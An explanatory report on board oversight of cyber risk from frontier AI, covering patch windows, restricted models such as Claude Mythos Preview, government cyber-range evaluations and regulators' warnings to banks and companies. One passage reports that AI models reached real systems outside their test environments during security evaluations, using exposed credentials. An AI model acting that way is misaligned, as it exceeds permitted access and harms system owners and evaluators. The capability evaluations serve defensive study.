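# Board oversight of cybersecurity risk from frontier AI systems

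## What boards oversee and what frontier AI changed

In board oversight of cybersecurity risk, company directors make sure that managers keep the danger from computer attacks within limits the company can bear. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, began in 2026 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, sometimes within hours. This weakened directors' long-standing assumption that a serious attack needed rare human skill. A company cannot repair every flaw at once, so someone has to decide how long a known flaw may stay open and who is accountable for that decision.

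### Who decides what

A company's board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, and supervises the managers who run the company. Its main decision on cybersecurity is the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk the company may take and of what kind. Most boards delegate the detailed review to a committee, usually the audit or risk committee. The committee questions managers at length and reports back to the full board, which remains responsible for the result.

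Management turns the risk appetite into budgets, rules and staff. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the company's cybersecurity, normally proposes the rules and reports on how well they work. But the CISO seldom owns the systems that need repair. They belong to the head of a factory or a payments business, who may have good reasons to delay, since installing a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw) can take a system offline or break another program that depends on it. If the CISO wants a server patched tonight and the factory head wants to wait for a shutdown in three weeks, someone senior to both has to decide, within limits the board agreed beforehand.

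Such a limit can be short. For example, a board might require managers to repair critical flaws on internet-facing systems within seven days, and require a named executive's signature and an end date for any exception. The board then checks how many repairs met the deadline, how old the oldest open flaw is, and how often executives have renewed the same exception. It leaves the choice of patches to managers because directors meet only a handful of times a year, a large company may have thousands of repairs to schedule between meetings, and few directors could judge them anyway. A board that picked the patches would also have a stake in its choices, leaving no one impartial above management to check them.

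### One vulnerability, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. Suppose a manufacturer runs file-transfer software whose code has contained a vulnerability for years.

| Day | Event | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher finds the flaw and tells the software's maker in private | Nothing specific, since it does not know |
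| 40 | The maker releases a patch and discloses the flaw to the public | Install the patch, or isolate the server until it can |
| 54 | An outsider builds a working exploit by studying the patch | The same, more urgently |
| 61 | The manufacturer installs the patch on its last affected server | Look for signs that an attacker got in earlier |

The patch window is the time between a patch becoming available and its installation, here the 21 days from day 40 to day 61. The manufacturer's risk during that time is its patch-window exposure. Disclosure helps both defenders and attackers, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw from what changed. In this case that takes two weeks, which leaves the server exposed to a working exploit for the remaining seven days.

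If an AI model instead produces a working exploit by day 41, the manufacturer's exposure to it rises from 7 days to 20, even though the manufacturer does nothing differently. A company with a ten-day patching rule would have patched four days before the slower exploit was ready, but nine days after the faster one. A limit that a board approved some years ago can therefore come to allow much more risk without anyone changing it. The US government's three-day patching rule is one response to this problem.

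No patch exists from day 0 to day 40, so even the strictest patching rule can't help. A flaw that attackers discover in that period is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The manufacturer then has to rely on a compensating control, such as cutting the server off from the rest of the network, or on a design that stops one break-in from giving attackers access to everything else. A board that receives reports only on patching speed won't learn how well the manufacturer is protected during this period.

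AI affects both the zero-day period, before a patch exists, and the patch window, between a patch's release and its installation. When a defender finds a flaw early and the software's maker fixes it, the zero-day danger shrinks, but the new patch starts a patch window at every company that uses the software, so finding more flaws creates more patch windows.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

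On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could secure critical software before others had comparable tools (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said that the serious flaws the model had discovered ran into the thousands, that no major operating system or browser was free of them, and that it expected this ability to spread before long to people less interested in using it safely (quoted in Willison, 2026).

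Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at the company explained that the model could turn a vulnerability into exploit primitives, which are small building blocks such as a way to read memory that should be off limits, and then join them into a complete attack. They named this as one of the primary reasons for restricting access. On the invented timeline above, this skill moves day 54 towards day 41.

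The restriction gave defenders some time to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme into three access tiers that security teams can apply for. However, finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker writes a patch and users install it.

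Within the month, the US Treasury met bank chief executives in response, and British ministers wrote to company leaders. Both had reason to want a judgement from someone other than the seller.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

That judgement came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed any expert-level task before April 2025.

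Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

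The test ranges had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The most widely repeated figure came from an open letter to business leaders on 15 April. In that letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI assessed frontier capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's published figure is slightly different and much narrower. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time under a fixed limit on how much text it may process.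 That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months.

Doubling every four months gives eightfold growth in a year, well above the nearly sixfold growth from doubling every 4.7 months. Still, the ministers probably did not exaggerate. Mythos Preview and another new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both landed well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a faster one. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using data from METR, a research non-profit. The test is weak at the top of its scale, however. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test could measure little further improvement. A doubling of task length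 also does not mean a doubling of danger, so a director who hears "capabilities double every four months" should ask what was measured.

### From April to December 2026

AISI's results went out of date quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route planted by the designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy had none and that its security controls were stronger.

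OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The medians are more useful than the record time in the headline, and at those prices an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

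April's caveat still partly applies. Zero Energy had automated security controls, which answers the complaint that the older ranges were undefended. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team watched the network or responded, the range had no cloud systems or real users, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version's help with hacking. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, roughly that of an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI nonetheless regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

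The security testing company Irregular reached a more reserved verdict on one of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but could not break into fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy's evaluation doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it tested whether a model can get through a good network that nobody is watching. Neither result undermines the protection a company gets from having staff who respond to alarms around the clock.

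OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their own models but not open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A later comparison, summarised in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, puts the lag at about four months on short tasks and seven on cyber ranges, though the second figure is less certain because it is based on fewer scenarios. If the lag holds, boards should assume that ordinary criminals may have the capabilities of today's restricted models during the next financial year.

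### What defenders have found and what attackers have done

Outside the laboratory, the better evidence so far comes from defenders. AISI ran several frontier models against a test copy of its own systems, and each found something worth patching. In June, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on British departments that had tried frontier models on their own systems. The government published a larger result in December. Its trial, which Chapman (2026) identifies as Project Dromos in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, as *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (iTnews, 2026) also reported. These were the departments' real systems, which a cyber range cannot offer. The total does not show how many of the flaws were serious, how many an ordinary scanner would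 have caught, or whether an attacker had found any of them first.

AI models also broke into real systems without any criminal directing them. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their test environments during security evaluations. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, they mostly used basic means such as login details left exposed.

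On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks by criminals and hostile states. The position was much the same on 3 November. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed to single updates that fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities and to more than a thousand patches in the Linux kernel in one month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation.

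Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers took frameworks that security testers use to direct AI agents and ran them on cheap open models or on commercial models, using illegally resold access. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little. They are also noisy, which makes them easy for defenders to detect, at least until someone builds a quieter agent.

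The November statement is consistent with the earlier ones because they concern different things. Officials had been watching for a surge of attacks on the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities, and the NCSC did not report one. It reported attackers using AI against old weaknesses, none of them, in its words, new or novel. It gave a forgotten key and an unprotected interface as examples of what an agent can now find in minutes. A patch would have fixed neither, because both are mistakes in how an organisation looks after its systems. A board report that covers only patch windows would miss them.

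### How the sceptical case has held up

Sceptics made several arguments in the spring and summer of 2026, some of which have held up better than others. One is that automated flaw finding is not new, which is true. Security researchers have for decades used fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes, and in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines found and repaired flaws without human help. Every model AISI tried also found something useful, which suggests that no single model's release was the turning point. But fuzzers do not plan a route through a company's network, as the Astra models repeatedly did on a network where nobody had left them one.

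Another argument, which the research group Epoch AI set out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. That was a fair point in June, but it was always a weak guide to the following year, because attackers need time to build tools around a model. The NCSC's November report suggests that they have begun to do so. There has still been no catastrophe of the kind the sceptics had in mind, but that is no longer a good reason to think attackers are leaving the technology alone.

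The argument for basic defences has held up best. Geller (2026) reported in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* that government and industry leaders still considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. In the letter that raised the alarm, Kendall and Jarvis conceded that most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. In November, after the rise had begun, the NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals.

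Yet "do the basics" is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the basics is prompt patching, and how fast a company needs to patch depends on the attacker. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, read AISI's April evaluation as showing that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation is getting shorter. That inference is reasonable, but AISI measured success on simulated networks, not how fast criminals turn new patches into exploits. For now, the case for shorter patch windows rests mainly on what models have done in tests, Anthropic's account of how well Mythos Preview builds exploits, and the short lag before open models catch up. The attacks seen by late November do not yet add much to that case, but a board that waits for stronger evidence from attacks will be setting its patching deadline after the exploits have arrived.

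## The US Treasury's meeting with bank chief executives, April 2026

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury in Washington. They wanted to discuss how Mythos and similar models could affect bank security. The meeting is a useful case for studying the effect of an official warning, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises banks and can put pressure on one that ignores it. But the warning's effect is hard to isolate because so much else happened that week.

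### Who met, and what they discussed

The most detailed account, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), relies on anonymous sources, who listed five chief executives: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which Banking Dive describes as a trade group for the eight largest US banks.

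Bloomberg's sources said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Some of the sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

At least four people have confirmed parts of this account under their own names. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers at the Treasury "to make sure that they were aware of them" (Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also confirmed the meeting on 27 April and called such discussions "extremely beneficial" to protecting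 the banking system (*Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, 2026). Solomon discussed the meeting on Goldman's earnings call.

The fourth account comes from Bessent himself, who played the meeting down. In an interview on 13 April, transcribed in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), he said that it "wasn't really to sound the alarm" and that the press had overdramatized it. He said the chief executives happened to be in town, so it was convenient to bring them in to discuss cybersecurity and hear their thoughts. But he also said that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had increased. His account and the anonymous one differ mainly in tone, and both can be true if officials arranged the meeting at short notice because the chief executives were already in town.

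American Banker's *'AI is our friend'* places the meeting at the White House, with Anthropic executives present. Hassett, Solomon and Bloomberg's sources all placed it at the Treasury, so American Banker probably has the location wrong, and its report that Anthropic attended needs better support. None of these accounts mentions a specific demand, such as a shorter patching deadline. As far as the public record shows, the officials told the banks to be careful and let them decide how.

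### Two days of secrecy

Bloomberg first reported the meeting on Thursday 9 April. Reuters found two sources of its own the same day, and CNBC confirmed the story on Friday, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. A Treasury spokesman gave CBS News a statement that promised further "coordination meetings" with regulators and institutions but did not describe this one, according to *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*.

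The Bank of Canada and Canada's finance ministry also met bank executives on Friday to discuss cybersecurity, and Mythos was among the topics.

### From the Treasury to a boardroom

Bessent and Powell gave their warning to chief executives. It can affect what a board does only if the other directors hear about it and require managers to answer questions about it.

Bank chief executives have a reason to pass on the regulators' concern, because supervisors have power over their banks. The *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes the powers of its publisher, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC examiners rate a bank's information technology and can require the bank to correct problems. A bank must report a serious computer incident to its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.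 The OCC's guidelines set minimum standards for how directors oversee risk at banks with $50 billion or more in assets. Regulators also require banks to hold some capital against cyber attacks and other operational failures. So when the chair of the Federal Reserve says he is worried, a bank's chief executive can expect examiners to ask about it later.

Executives are under more pressure to act on a warning when they hear it with their rivals than when they hear it alone and can decide that it applies to somebody else. An executive who doesn't want to run the bank that did the least knows that the four competitors in the room may act on the warning, and that supervisors will be able to compare the results.

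People who were not invited then learn of the warning from press coverage. Suppose a director of one of these banks reads about the meeting. She asks the chair of the risk committee what management is doing about it, and the chair puts it on the next agenda. The CISO has to write a paper for the committee and find out, for example, how many days the bank takes to install a critical patch on an internet-facing system. If the answer is 30, the committee has to decide whether to accept or change that number, and the minutes will record its decision.

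Those minutes also matter if the bank later suffers an attack. After such a public warning, it can hardly argue that nobody told it AI had changed the risk. Its directors could still defend their response as sensible, but they would need evidence of it.

The same argument soon reached companies that no bank supervisor oversees. On 15 April, eight days after the private meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent clients a memo titled *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The firm advised companies in general to patch faster, check their software suppliers, limit access to systems and improve detection. It acknowledged that none of these measures was new, but said the risk Anthropic had described and the urgency of the Treasury meeting were reasons to pay more attention to them now.

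The message from the meeting can get lost at any point before it reaches the board. The chief executive may dismiss it as old news, or the CISO may reuse last quarter's slides. A director who asks "are we protected?" will probably hear "yes", and the discussion will end there. A question that asks for a number of days is harder to evade.

### Research on executive attention

This chain fits a theory from management research. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, William Ocasio (1997) argued that what a company does depends on which issues and answers its decision-makers focus on. Their focus depends on their situation, and the company's rules, resources and relationships determine who ends up in which situation. He defined attention to include noticing an issue, interpreting it, and spending time and effort on it.

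On this view, a meeting at the Treasury holds a chief executive's attention for an afternoon, and then other business takes over. The warning lasts only if it enters one of the company's regular channels, such as a committee agenda or a budget round. That seems right, but Ocasio's paper is theoretical and contains no estimate of how much effect a warning has.

There is some evidence that government action can shift executives' attention. Theresa Cho and Donald Hambrick (2006) studied US airlines before and after the deregulation of 1978, using letters to shareholders to measure executives' attention. Attention moved towards entrepreneurial matters after deregulation, and airlines where it moved further changed their strategies more. But deregulation changed which routes an airline could fly and what it could charge, so an executive who ignored it would have lost money quickly. Ignoring a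 warning about cyber attacks may have no consequences for years.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) examined whether supervisors' attention changes how banks behave. They used records of supervisors' working time to show that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, even after allowing for size and complexity. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower by size in their own districts. The more closely watched banks held safer loans and were less volatile, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

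Their result supports the idea that supervisors have real influence, but it concerns loans and years of steady examination. Neither study gives a figure that could be applied to one meeting about software. If anything, the result suggests that what examiners do in the months after a warning matters more than the warning.

### What the banks told investors

The banks reported first-quarter results the following week, so there is a rough record of what their chief executives were willing to say in public.

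| Bank and date of call | Chief executive at the meeting? | What the chief executive told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 13 April | Yes | The bank has Mythos and is accelerating its investment in cyber resilience |
| JPMorganChase, 14 April | No | The bank is testing Mythos; AI has made defence harder, but the bank is very well protected |
| Morgan Stanley, 15 April | Yes | The bank is using a test version of Mythos and needs to "get our gloves up" |
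| Bank of America, 15 April | Yes | AI offers new ways to reduce the workforce |
| Citigroup, same week | Yes | Defence, including against cyber fraud, is one of four ways the bank looks at AI |

The best evidence that the meeting had an effect comes from Goldman. Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the bank was "supplementing" its defences after the regulators' warning. That timing is accurate, but Solomon did not say the warning was the reason. In the fuller quotation in Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*, he said that the group had also gone to the Treasury to talk about cyber risk in previous years, and that there was "nothing new in that focus". The extra investment was part of work already under way, and he did not say how much it was.

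Solomon discussed the subject because someone on the call asked him about the meeting. Once the press had reported the meeting, a chief executive had to explain to investors what the bank was doing about AI and cyber attacks, and a vague answer would have looked bad. This effect was small, and it came from the press coverage at least as much as from the meeting.

JPMorganChase was paying attention to cybersecurity before the meeting. Dimon's *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026) is dated 6 April, the day before, and Constellation Research notes that it named cybersecurity as the top priority. In May, Dimon said that cyber had been the bank's biggest risk "for years" (Fortune, 2026). That remark is weaker evidence than the letter, because an executive might say it afterwards to avoid looking surprised.

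The spending figures are of little use in judging the meeting's effect because they date from the first quarter, which ended a week before it. Goldman's operating expenses rose 14% that quarter, which the bank attributed mostly to transaction costs and pay. Cybersecurity Dive cites a KPMG survey in which banks' projected AI spending over the next 12 months reached $177 million, up 33% from the previous quarter. That figure covers all AI spending, although 80% of the executives included cyber and data security in their AI budgets. If the second-quarter figure rose by another third, someone could easily credit the Treasury with a trend that began before the meeting.

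### What supervisors did afterwards

US supervisors asked little of the banks in most of what they did over the following months. If steady supervision has more effect than a single warning, those actions are a better test of how serious the warning was.

On 17 April, ten days after the meeting, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty mathematical model. The agencies must have been working on the revision well before the meeting. The new version leaves out generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The OCC said the three agencies would ask for information on banks' use of such systems. Bowman explained that examiners had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that new technology might need a different approach.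 She may be right, and the change makes it easier for a bank to adopt AI tools for defence, but it also removed an expectation without yet replacing it.

Bowman's speech contained no new cyber requirement either. She said that supervisors would keep watching developments, communicate the risks and refine their approach. The OCC's June report, which Congress requires every year, describes meetings the agency holds for particular groups, including board members and CISOs. These would be a direct way to reach directors, but the OCC was holding them anyway. In December 2025, the agency had also proposed raising the threshold for its standards on directors' oversight from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would exempt all but the very largest banks.

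The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), released on 16 July, says that examiners from the three agencies may now review a bank's most sensitive documents on the bank's premises instead of copying them onto government systems. If the agencies suffer a material breach of confidential supervisory information, they will tell the affected banks within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them. This is sensible, since a regulator's file on a bank's weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker, but it is a promise about the supervisors' own security.

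The administration had also set up Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity hub for banks. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that banks submitting vulnerabilities to the hub could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. This gives boards an awkward choice, because sharing a flaw may help other banks fix it but also creates a dated record that the bank knew about it. A bank that shares a flaw therefore needs to be able to show how it responded.

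Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent on 3 June that he had "merely convened a meeting" and had asked for access to Mythos while weakening supervision (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision staff by 30% and the loss of almost a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws.

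Warren's most interesting point concerns a rule that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025. It would let examiners act against an unsafe practice only if material financial harm to the bank was likely, not merely possible or plausible. Warren argued that a known flaw that nobody has yet exploited might not pass that test. Most exposure during the patch window is of this kind. A bank with thousands of open flaws may be in serious danger overall even though no single flaw is likely to cause material harm. The proposal does say that cybersecurity deficiencies can count as unsafe, so examiners would keep some power to act, and Warren is a political opponent of the whole deregulation programme. But she is right that a test based on likelihood suits loan losses better than open vulnerabilities.

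### Separating the warning from the announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos on the same day as the meeting, and any bank with a competent security team would have looked into it without being asked by Bessent and Powell. JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it had direct contact with Anthropic. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had also briefed officials and some companies before the release.

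The banks and the officials had been worrying about this for some time. In February, the Treasury finished a project with the industry on AI and cybersecurity that produced six sets of guidance, according to the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. Details of Mythos leaked in late March, and cybersecurity stocks fell. Some weeks before the meeting, Bessent warned about attacks on banks and payment systems in a speech in Dallas. He and the vice president had also been questioning technology companies, according to Torre News' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

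The banks may also have influenced Bessent. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which banks use to send each other money, had helped draw Bessent's attention to the subject. Advanced models had also made banks more worried about an outage that would hamper their ability to send money. If some of the warnings came from the banks, at least some of the executives he summoned in April already held the view he was supposed to be giving them. That would fit with Solomon's remark about earlier meetings.

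Dimon missed the meeting, but a week later he sounded much like Solomon and Pick, who had attended. He described his bank as testing Mythos, worried about attacks and confident in its defences. Moynihan did attend, but American Banker quotes him on headcount and not on security. These remarks give no support to the idea that attendance explains what chief executives said that week, though a comparison of five banks, one of them a partner of Anthropic, can't settle the question.

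A proper test would compare the banks whose chiefs attended with slightly smaller banks that were not invited. But both groups learned about Mythos on Tuesday, and both could read about the meeting on Thursday. The warning was private for only two days, and no bank in the table held an earnings call in that time. Only internal records, which supervisors could request, could show whether, for example, a chief executive attended the meeting on Tuesday and ordered a review of patching on Wednesday.

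The banks would probably have taken most of their public steps in response to the announcement alone. The meeting likely had a smaller effect. It made the subject harder to put off and gave investors, lawyers and directors something to ask about. It may have mattered more at companies with no link to Anthropic, where people could dismiss a story about an AI model as marketing but not one about the chair of the Federal Reserve.

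### Objections to a private summons

One complaint is that such a meeting causes alarm. Officials call in the bankers at short notice and say nothing in public, and two days later people read about an "urgent" meeting and have to guess what was discussed. Bessent blamed the press for the drama. But when a Fox News interviewer asked him on 3 May whether Americans should worry about AI being used to hack their bank accounts, he answered, "You should."

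The harm from the meeting looks small, though avoidable, because none of the accounts describes customers moving their money and cybersecurity stocks fell before it took place. In May, the FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, issued a written statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the British Treasury, so anyone could read what the regulators thought the risk was. A similar statement published on the day of the Washington meeting would have left people with less to guess about.

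The second complaint, that the format favours large banks, is stronger. The OCC alone supervises 961 banks, and 695 of them have less than $1 billion in assets. The chief executives of these smaller banks learned of the warning from newspapers. Starting with the biggest banks is defensible, because the failure of one could spread through the whole system. But small banks have fewer security staff and depend heavily on outside suppliers, and Dimon said that not everything banks rely on is as well protected as the banks are. Bowman acknowledged three weeks later that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. A large bank with both the briefing and the model can find its flaws first, while a small one may have to wait for its software supplier to issue a patch and then install it with a much smaller team.

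The meeting also raised the suspicion that the Treasury was advertising for Anthropic. The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell's A.I. Anxiety* noted that some sceptics had called Anthropic's move fearmongering or marketing, and summoning the country's top bankers to hear how powerful a product is gives that product strong publicity. A week later, Bessent praised the model as a "step function change" in abilities that would help keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

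This is a weak account of his motives, because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and the British AI Security Institute's tests soon gave independent grounds for concern. It is partly right about the effect, since by mid-April banks were telling investors that they had Mythos, as they might any other advantage. Officials could have reduced the problem by talking about what the whole class of models could do, as Bessent did in May when he said that other AI companies would follow. Directors can also act on the warning without buying anything from Anthropic, through the faster patching, tighter access and better detection that Sullivan & Cromwell recommended.

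## British ministers' letters to company leaders, 2025 and 2026

British ministers addressed written warnings to the heads of the largest companies, then to every business in the country, and later invited companies to sign a public pledge. The British response is therefore easier to count than the American one, in which Bessent and Powell warned a handful of bankers in private, but the counts are a poor guide to what boards did.

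### What the ministers asked for

On 13 October 2025, three cabinet ministers, the security minister and the heads of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency wrote to the chairs and chief executives of leading companies, including all of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies listed in London. The UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025) made three requests, two of which concern the government schemes Early Warning and Cyber Essentials. Early Warning is a free NCSC service that alerts an organisation to signs of an attack on its network. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate showing that an organisation has basic protections in place.

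Kendall and Jarvis wrote to company leaders on 15 April 2026 because of AI, citing Claude Mythos Preview and the AI Security Institute's tests of it. The October 2025 letter had not mentioned AI, but its requests were much the same.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Chairs and chief executives of leading companies | Leaders of every business |
| The board | Make cyber risk a priority, use the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, rehearse a destructive attack | The same, and discuss cyber risk at the next meeting if the board has not done so recently |
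| Cyber Essentials | Require it from suppliers and apply its controls in-house | Get certified and build it into the supply chain |
| Early Warning | Register, and advise suppliers to register | Register, and follow NCSC advice |
| Reply | Confirm receipt and name a senior contact | None requested |

The April letter also pointed small businesses to a simpler toolkit and to the free insurance that comes with Cyber Essentials. The ministers wrote that the defences against AI-driven attacks are the same ones the government already recommended. They did not ask boards in either letter how long their companies take to install a patch, so a board could follow both letters in full and still keep a 30-day patching rule.

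The nearest thing to a deadline is in Cyber Essentials, which has long required certificate holders to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days. A director would have to know to look there. The rule predates Mythos, and a company that patches on day 14 complies even if attackers had a working exploit on day 1.

Dropping the request for a reply probably mattered too. A chair who received the October letter knew that officials could list who had answered. Officials can't make such a list for an open letter, and its readers, unlike the bankers at the Treasury, can easily assume it is meant for some other company.

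The October signatories also wrote that more than 90% of company boards already recognised cyber security as a critical priority, and that the task was to turn this into action. If that figure is right, most directors already knew the subject was important and needed to know what to do about it. Both letters referred them to the Code for this.

### The Cyber Governance Code of Practice

The UK government published its *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* on 8 April 2025, with free training for directors. The Code is for the boards of medium and large organisations, not for the staff who run security day to day. It contains 22 actions under five principles.

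| Principle | Number of actions | Example of what directors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 5 | Define the organisation's cyber risk appetite and check that there is a plan to meet it |
| Strategy | 4 | Check that resources match the agreed risks |
| People | 4 | Take training to improve their own understanding |
| Incident planning, response and recovery | 4 | Check that the organisation rehearses its plan at least once a year |
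| Assurance and oversight | 5 | Require formal reports at least every quarter, with metrics and a tolerance for each |

A board can use these actions to control the company's patch-window exposure, although the Code never mentions patching. A retailer's directors could, for example, make the number of days taken to install a critical patch one of their metrics and set a tolerance of ten days. Another action is to check that the company's defences reflect changes in the threat, and the arrival of Mythos plainly changed it. A board that followed the Code would therefore have reconsidered its ten-day tolerance in the spring of 2026, even without a letter from ministers.

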